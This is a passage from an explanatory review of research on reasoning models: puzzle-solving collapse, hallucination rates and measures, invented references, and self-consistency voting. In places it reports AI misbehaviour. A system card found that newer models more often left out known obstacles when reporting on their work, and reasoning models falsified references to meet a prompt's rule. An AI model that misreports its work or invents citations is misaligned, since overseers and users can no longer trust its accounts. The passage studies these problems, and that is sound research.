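One illegal move makes a whole solution wrong, so accuracy can fall steeply as disks are added, even if a model is equally reliable on every move. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete it with probability 0.999^(2^N − 1). That is about 77% for 8 disks (255 moves), 36% for 10 (1,023 moves) and 2% for 12 (4,095 moves).

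This simple model explains some of Apple's results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At the same rate, it would succeed about 3% of the time with nine disks, and the chance of no successes in 25 attempts would be more than 40%. The drop to zero at nine disks can therefore be explained without a new kind of failure. At this error rate, half of all first mistakes would also come within about 100 moves, however long the full solution was. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 100.

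A constant error rate per move doesn't explain some other results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. River Crossing fits even less well. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time should solve it 93% of the time. Claude usually went wrong at about the fourth move, although it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time.

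So the error rate must depend on the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives each next move, while River Crossing requires trying different boatloads and checking who is left on each bank. Another reason, Shojaee and colleagues suggest, is that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare in training data.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits long, repetitive tasks poorly. They propose that small errors in attention accumulate over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

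accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × moves²))

The table compares this with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move. The value of r, 0.00001, is invented and makes the two nearly agree at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant accuracy per move | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 79% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 9% |

With accumulating error, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, which looks more like a collapse.

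To test this directly, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves. They numbered the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not help, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the formula fitted the results. They take this as evidence that the models fail because small slips accumulate, not because their reasoning fails.

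A good fit only modestly supports their explanation, since other causes could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked once the prompt prescribed a method. A multiplication experiment provides stronger evidence. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, Flash became more accurate than the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. One would expect this result if models lose track of which digit to use.

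### Objections to the test

The best-known reply to Apple, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. This short comment attributes most of the failures to the design of the experiments. Lawsen had the main idea and ran the tests, but credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Readers found errors in early versions, which Lawsen acknowledges in the revised comment.

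Models may fail on long puzzles because the full solution exceeds their output limit. Lawsen first assumed that models had to repeat the list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would exhaust a 64,000-token limit at about seven disks. The corrected estimate is 10 tokens per move, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and 12 need about 41,000. The limit therefore can't explain a failure at eight disks.

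Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early probably explains some failures on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They nevertheless removed the tests with more than 12 disks.

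Apple's River Crossing tests used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. With six or more pairs, no solution exists, so a model that correctly recognized this would still have scored zero. The objection that these puzzles were impossible is plainly right, and the revised paper leaves them out. It adds that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. The error therefore invalidates the results for six or more pairs but not the failures at three.

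Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves directly. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is a fair reply, but supplying the procedure didn't help in their own experiment, so the difficulty probably lies in carrying it out over hundreds of moves, as Lawsen's experiment also suggests. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether doing that without a mistake should count as reasoning.

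Access to code matters a great deal in practice. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of generated problem, including Tower of Hanoi, and limited each puzzle's size so that the solution fit in the model's output. Even so, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower without tools than with them.

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid solution, although the checking program accepted either. The prompt in Apple's revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

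### Random choices and shorter steps

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. At a setting called temperature zero, it always chooses the likeliest one. If the random choices caused the mistakes, this setting should prevent them.

Shojaee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% at eight disks and failed at nine. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. The result is evidence against blaming random choices alone, but errors could still accumulate without them, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

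However, the difference between eight disks and nine means very little. There is only one eight-disk puzzle, and a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer to it every time. Twenty-five attempts therefore provide little more evidence than one, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single attempt.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, worked around the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so long output can't be the whole explanation.

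Slips could still explain part of the failure, since all 255 moves had to be right and nothing corrected a mistake. But shorter replies should have reduced the kind of error that builds up over a long text. The model may also have struggled to work out the next move from a position in the middle of a solution. A second experiment fits this idea. Two copies of the model took turns and did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials they moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

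On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the models Apple had tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and the model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version on which earlier models had failed. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The size of a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty here. Moving 100 pairs is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

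The clearest evidence that models can perform the individual steps comes from the MAKER system. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Cognizant used GPT-4.1 mini, a small chat model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model the procedure, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and kept asking until one answer led every other by three votes.

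It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per move, this would be practically impossible without voting. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of accepting a wrong move to about (0.001 ÷ 0.999)³, or one in a billion, which leaves roughly a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole solution. This calculation assumes independent errors, which was only partly true, since one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting.

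Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. But MAKER doesn't retest Apple's claim, because software passed the position from one call to the next and voting removed the errors, whereas the models Apple tested had to do everything in one reply.

In a newer design, *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write the resulting position after every move. Researchers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks, which they cannot do from a list of moves alone.

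### Models released since August 2025

DeepSeek-V3.1, from August 2025, shows almost no change on Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) places the model's limit at roughly seven or eight disks, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though the test stopped at eight.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in Apple's study. All six models solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not collapse at the fourth. These two therefore failed at a later point than Claude, but the results don't show how much later because they are reported by level instead of by number of disks.

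GPT-5 Pro also collapsed at the fourth level, even though it had the best overall score on the nine puzzles. In this study, "collapse" means the model gave no complete, readable answer within its token budget. GPT-5 Pro may have made no wrong moves and only failed to write out the full list, so Lawsen's objection could still apply. The related GPT-5 wrote some very long valid plans in the planning tests.

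GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on River Crossing than the other four, which frequently collapsed from the second level onward. In Checker Jumping, some models collapsed as early as the second level, and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that models rely on shortcuts. Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of that argument because the number of moves doubles with each added disk, so the paper's own formula, which gives every step the same chance of being correct, also predicts a sharp drop.

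It is less clear whether chains of thought also shorten in the newer models. Utsho and colleagues describe some chains that grew longer on hard puzzles but still ended in a wrong answer, and others that became repetitive or broke off.

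## Invented facts and unanswerable questions

A model that misplaces a disk in Tower of Hanoi could in principle find its mistake, because the prompt contains the rules and the starting position. But a prompt asking for an obscure politician's birthday contains nothing the model can check its answer against. If the model never learned the date, it can only guess or decline to answer. Researchers call a false guess a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, and they call declining to answer abstention.

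### What thinking can add

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, describe the limit in terms of information. They consider facts that nobody could infer from the question or from general patterns. Without a search tool, a model's answer can depend on such a fact only through what training left in the weights:

information about the fact in the answer ≤ information about the fact in the weights

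A chain of thought can only work with what the weights contain. If they contain the fact that a person's birthday is in March, but not the day, the model has about a 1 in 31 chance of naming the right day, however long its reasoning is. Extra steps can help with a calculation because the question itself determines the answer.

This is an upper limit, and a model that answers immediately may fall well short of it. Thinking might help it recall a fact that doesn't come up at once, or combine several facts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same Qwen3-32B weights with reasoning off and on. Reasoning helped the model recover a few facts. Its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 questions that its creators selected to be difficult for GPT-4.

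### Three ways to count errors

Studies of hallucination use at least three measures, and they can rank the same two models differently:

- share correct = correct answers ÷ all questions
- share wrong = wrong answers ÷ all questions
- share wrong among attempted = wrong answers ÷ questions attempted

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A attempts 60 and gets 20 wrong, while model B attempts 95 and gets 35 wrong.

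| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Declined | 40 | 5 |
| Share wrong among attempted | 33% | 37% |

B gives the right answer 60 times and A only 40, so B looks more reliable to someone who wants answers. But A makes fewer false statements, and a slightly smaller share of its answers is false, so it looks more reliable to someone worried about being misinformed.

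The choice between A and B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, A is worth 40 − 20*k* and B is worth 60 − 35*k*. The two are equal when *k* is about 1.3. B is better when *k* is lower, as in a pub quiz, and A is better when *k* is higher, as with drug doses.

Many tests count only correct answers, which in effect sets *k* to zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes much of the problem to this kind of scoring, in training as well as in tests. DeepSeek's reward for correct final answers also favors guessing, because "I don't know" would earn no more than a wrong answer.

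### o3 and o1 on questions about people

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. The table gives the card's figures in percent.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47 | 59 | 36 |
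| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44 | 51 | 79 |

OpenAI had expected the poor result for o4-mini because smaller models have less knowledge. It wrote that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The company said the cause needed more research.

The figures fit that description. The card gives no denominator for the hallucination rate, but if accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA and o3 attempted 92%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Under the scoring above, o3 is the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the credit for a right one.

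The share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3. If the card's rate is already a share of attempted answers, the rise was from 16% to 33%. The questions that o1 declined were probably harder than the ones it answered, so a model that attempts them will usually have a higher error rate, even if it knows as much and reasons as well.

Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA. A more basic problem is that o1 is itself a reasoning model, so the comparison shows a change between two generations of reasoning models, not whether reasoning causes hallucination.

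### Later system cards

OpenAI later changed its tests, which makes it hard to tell whether this result holds for its newer models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Aigazine, a secondary source, OpenAI now used thousands of prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had another model check the replies. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, because one response can contain many claims.

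Most of the apparent fall from o3's 33% must come from the change of test. OpenAI chose PersonQA to elicit hallucinations, and most claims in an ordinary conversation are much easier to get right. On the newer test, the rate rose before it fell.

By September 2026 the test had changed again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test for factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged one by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings.

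This is good news about Astra, but the method may exaggerate the gain. If many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, they are in the test because Sol got them wrong, and almost any other model would do better on them. The card includes a similar warning about its jailbreak tests, which use prompts that OpenAI designed to get past earlier models' refusals.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. This benchmark probably covers claims about the model itself rather than facts about the world, because the numbers match a test described elsewhere in the post, on which Astra was three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the two figures to 2% and 9.4% after publishing the post,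 then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This honesty problem is different from inventing a fact about a person, so it doesn't show whether the earlier improvement holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest release.

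Anthropic's reporting makes the three measures easier to calculate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives separate figures for wrong and "Unsure" answers on a difficult multilingual test. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. It therefore answered about 33% correctly, and 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong. A headline reporting the 12.1% figure would make the model look much more reliable than one reporting the 27% figure. The model also answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. o3's 49% was on the original SimpleQA, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that newer models know more.

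### Training recipes

Yao and colleagues tested whether differences in how developers train reasoning models affect factual recall. They compared each of twelve reasoning models with the model its developers had started from, or with the nearest available substitute. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
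| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Worked examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The full training recipe, used for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, helped on both tests, while either half alone usually hurt. Yao and colleagues found that models with only half the training tended to repeat one flawed line of thought. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their own reasoning. That would help explain why MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, since the model is unlikely to have forgotten two-thirds of the trivia it knew.

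The training recipe may not be the only cause. The full-recipe models include large developers' flagship products, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone are research models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparisons also vary in quality. The Qwen3-32B test is clean because it switches reasoning on and off in the same model, but DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, which had been through its own chat training.

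The choice of measure is a bigger problem for the question in the paper's title, because accuracy falls by the same amount whether a model invents an answer or admits that it doesn't know. o3 had both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate than o1, so the full recipe could likewise improve recall and still produce more false statements.

Later summaries can leave out the mixed result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), lists the study by Yao and colleagues among those that consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, although a third of the models in that study had improved on both tests.

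### Longer thinking and the decision to answer

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and counted the wrong answers. The models had no search tools. The researchers varied how long the models thought and told all but two of them to answer only when sure.

More reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its score was almost the same. The main exceptions are consistent with the information limit. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES but did not improve further at high effort. Each FRAMES question requires combining several facts. Gemini 2.5 improved when it had enough tokens to finish its reasoning, then levelled off.

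The share of wrong answers changed much more, and the direction varied by model. On SimpleQA, longer thinking raised it by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini, a model from xAI.

To find out why, the researchers looked at questions on which a model hallucinated at one level of thinking but not at the other. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question after thinking longer, it abstained instead in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest. When gpt-oss-20b started hallucinating at higher effort, it had declined the same question at lower effort in 95.0% of cases. So in both models, thinking longer mostly changed whether the model attempted an answer, and only rarely whether it could answer correctly.

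Percentages this high are less striking on SimpleQA than on other question sets. A model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers to gain or lose, so most changes must be between wrong answers and declined questions. But over 85% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations on the two other question sets also came from questions it had previously declined.

The study is less convincing about why gpt-oss-20b became more likely to answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the cause. In one chain of thought, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so 17% of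 one is more text than 46% of a low-effort chain. The model may therefore have settled on its answer later at high effort.

### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no answer, and the only right response is to abstain. One example is "In which year did Norway leave the European Union?", since Norway never joined. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) covers many kinds of unanswerable question. According to the summary in *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), AbstentionBench showed that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. This is consistent with how o1-preview often wrote out plans for impossible planning tasks. One plausible cause is that reasoning training relies on questions with checkable answers, so models get little practice at saying that no answer exists.

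For their own test, Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and technical terms to make more than 60,000 terms for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. A reply counts as a hallucination unless the model abstains. The table shows the hallucination rate for these invented terms, in percent.

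| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

The wording of the question had a large effect. When asked directly whether a term existed, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort almost always flagged that it might not, but it explained more than half of the terms when the question implied that they existed.

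Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but their evidence is thin. Their reasoning group consists of the distilled DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b, and they didn't compare either with the same weights without reasoning. The worst model in the table, Gemma 3, is an ordinary chat model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and did much better than both models in the reasoning group, but they list it separately as a proprietary model.

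gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low on every type of question. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the figures include only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If it tended to run out while trying to come up with an answer about a non-existent term, the missing replies would have included many hallucinations.

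A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment either. The models that abstained most often on invented terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones. The researchers also read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 contained a false statement about something related.

### Invented references

Asking a model for academic references is a practical test, because a reader can look each one up. Two studies from 2026 tested recent models this way, without search, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about reasoning.

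For *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately difficult because much of the best-known work in these fields appeared at conferences. With reasoning off, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's references violated the journal requirement, usually because they were real conference papers. At medium reasoning effort, 13.2% did. For Gemini, the share fell from 66.0% at minimal thinking to 26.0% at high.

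But the models now met the rule partly by falsifying references. With reasoning, 11% to 13% of references were real papers with altered details, such as a conference paper attributed to a journal, and another 11% to 12% did not exist. Niimi regards this as a fundamental limitation of reasoning. An altered reference is harder to spot than a correctly cited conference paper.

GPT-5.2 also improved greatly with reasoning on the same figures. Without reasoning, at most a quarter of its references could have been correctly labelled journal articles. With reasoning, 62% to 65% had none of the three faults, though some may have had smaller errors. Niimi's overall authenticity score, which doesn't penalise conference papers, rose slightly with reasoning for GPT-5.2 (from 1.48 to 1.56 out of 2) and fell for Gemini (from 1.57 to 1.37).

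The second study found a clearer benefit. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. A program searched for every reference in four bibliographic databases. It found a close match for 78.3% of references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort, a rise of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.3).

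With about 20,000 references in each condition, the rise is very unlikely to be chance, but its meaning is less certain. A reference without a match may still exist, and the study did not check whether the references were relevant. Only 7,334 references appeared in both the low-effort and the high-effort list for the same paper, so GPT-5.5 may have improved its score by choosing better-known works. Mobini and colleagues also scored summaries of the model's reasoning for signs of caution and checking. High effort produced more of both, but at a given level of effort, more cautious summaries were not accompanied by more verifiable references.

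### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense once one asks what a model could do instead of inventing something. GPT-5.5 could pick any relevant work, so it could use extra thinking to replace a doubtful reference with a safer one. A SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, and a model that doesn't know it can only guess or abstain. Niimi's prompt took away most of the remaining options. It demanded ten journal articles with every field filled in and no explanation, leaving the model only a confidence score in which to express doubt. (Whether confidence is a good guide to correctness is a separate question.)

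This doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b hallucinated more with extra thinking on SimpleQA but less on invented terms. The difference may come from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues told the model to answer only when sure, so at low effort it often abstained, and its hallucination rate could easily rise. Jung and Gonen gave no such instruction in the examples they print, and at low effort the model already invented most of its answers about meanings and places, so its rate could fall further. The two studies also covered different ranges of effort. Running gpt-oss-20b on both sets of questions with the same instruction and enough tokens to finish would show whether the results really conflict.

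The two studies of references are harder to reconcile on complete fabrication. Niimi found more of it with reasoning, while the share of references that Mobini and colleagues could not match at all fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The disagreement could come from the journal-only rule, the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, or the difference between switching reasoning on and merely increasing it. None of these studies tested o3 against o1, so they don't show whether o3's extra false claims about people came from its training, the length of its reasoning or a lower threshold for answering.

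## Agreement between repeated answers as a sign of correctness

Someone who can't check a model's answer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. In 2022, researchers used this idea in a method called self-consistency, which keeps the most common of several answers. It works if a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Wrong answers agree more often when a model reasons at length, but keeping the most common answer still raises accuracy.

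### Voting on the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 chains of thought for each question, choosing tokens partly at random so that the chains differed. They ignored the working and kept the most common final answer. One question was about a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM always chose the most likely token, it put the stops 40 miles apart. Two of its sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning.

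*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the method can work even for a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, that answer will get the most votes, and taking more samples makes this more certain.

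The gains were large on the models of 2022. Accuracy on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. Two weaker models also improved, from 17.1% to 27.7% and from 4.1% to 7.3%. Answers were more often correct when more of the samples agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a warning that the model is unsure.

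### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi tested the assumption behind voting with the same-weights comparison of Qwen3 described earlier, using versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The study covers 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond contains four-option multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro contains ten-option questions on many subjects. Each model answered every problem eight times. Half of the 74,944 answers came from Qwen3 and the rest from four other models.

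The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all wrong answers ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong attempts at the problem, and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. Suppose six of the eight attempts are wrong. If three give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the index is (3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0) ÷ (6×5) = 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27. If five give the same answer and one differs, the index is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

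The table shows the average index with thinking off and then on.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If thinking made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes the comparisons were independent, but the two sizes of Qwen3 answered the same problems. Althoubi therefore relies more on both sizes showing the effect on all five benchmarks.

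Even with thinking off, wrong answers to the same multiple-choice question often matched. On MMLU-Pro they matched about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the nine wrong options would match only 11% of the time. So the assumption that errors scatter was already a poor one for this kind of test.

Thinking also makes the model more accurate, which weakens the comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got at least two attempts wrong on 117 problems with thinking off and on only 25 with it on. Those 25 could be problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index was higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. The tenth comparison, AMC at 32 billion parameters, showed the largest rise in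 the table but had only seven such problems, so that rise is among the least reliable.

Mistakes in the official answers can still affect the results after the problems are matched. If an official answer is wrong, a strong model may give the true answer eight times and be marked as repeating the same error eight times. A few such problems could matter on MATH-500, where the matched comparisons use about 20 problems each. They would matter less on GPQA Diamond, where the comparisons use 94 and 77 problems.

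Althoubi also reports that thinking reduced the number of distinct answers across MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives fewer different answers anyway.

Reward training is one possible cause of concentrated errors. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training a model to maximize its average reward can lead it to put most of its probability on a single output. But Qwen3 had the same training in both modes, so training alone can't explain the difference between them. The chain of thought must contribute, perhaps by leading the model to the same wrong conclusion each time.

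The controlled result covers one model family, and no model in the study has more than 32 billion parameters. The other four models give some support. On MATH-500, two Olmo 3 Think models and Qwen3 with thinking enabled all had a higher index than two Gemma 3 chat models and Qwen3 with thinking disabled. On each multiple-choice test, the same held for 14 of the 16 possible pairings. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in the largest commercial models.

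### Why voting still helps

If wrong answers coincide more often, voting should work less well. But the spread of wrong answers matters mainly when most attempts are wrong. Suppose three out of eight attempts are right. If the five wrong answers split 2, 2 and 1, the right answer wins, but if all five are the same, it loses. When five or more attempts are right, the right answer wins regardless.

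Averaged over the ten comparisons, Qwen3 got fewer than half of its attempts right on 36.9% of problems with thinking off and 13.6% with thinking on. This drop largely reflects the accuracy gain from thinking. Even so, it means that errors can be more concentrated without making voting less useful overall, because they do harm on far fewer problems.

Voting captured about a quarter of the available improvement on MATH-500 in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Within Qwen3, the share was 31% with thinking on and 32% with it off for the smaller model, and 29% and 30% for the larger one. The close match is partly luck, since Qwen3's gains with thinking on came from eight problems at the smaller size and six at the larger. Althoubi also appears to measure improvement from the accuracy of a single attempt. Measuring from the average accuracy of all eight attempts instead gives a share of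 21% for the four reasoning models and 23% for the four non-reasoning ones. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting captured 16% of the available improvement in reasoning models and 9% in non-reasoning models.

Althoubi also tested directly for the expected harm, using problems where most attempts were wrong but at least one was right. Voting gave the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. The difference was in the same direction for both sizes of Qwen3, but there were too few problems to rule out chance.

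Voting has also lost some of its practical value because thinking is often a better use of the same computation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% with one attempt and thinking on, using about 5,300 tokens per problem. With thinking off, a vote over eight attempts scored 89.4% and used about 9,600 tokens. The larger version showed the same pattern.

### Agreement, probability and length

Wang and colleagues also proposed using low agreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Researchers often measure such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

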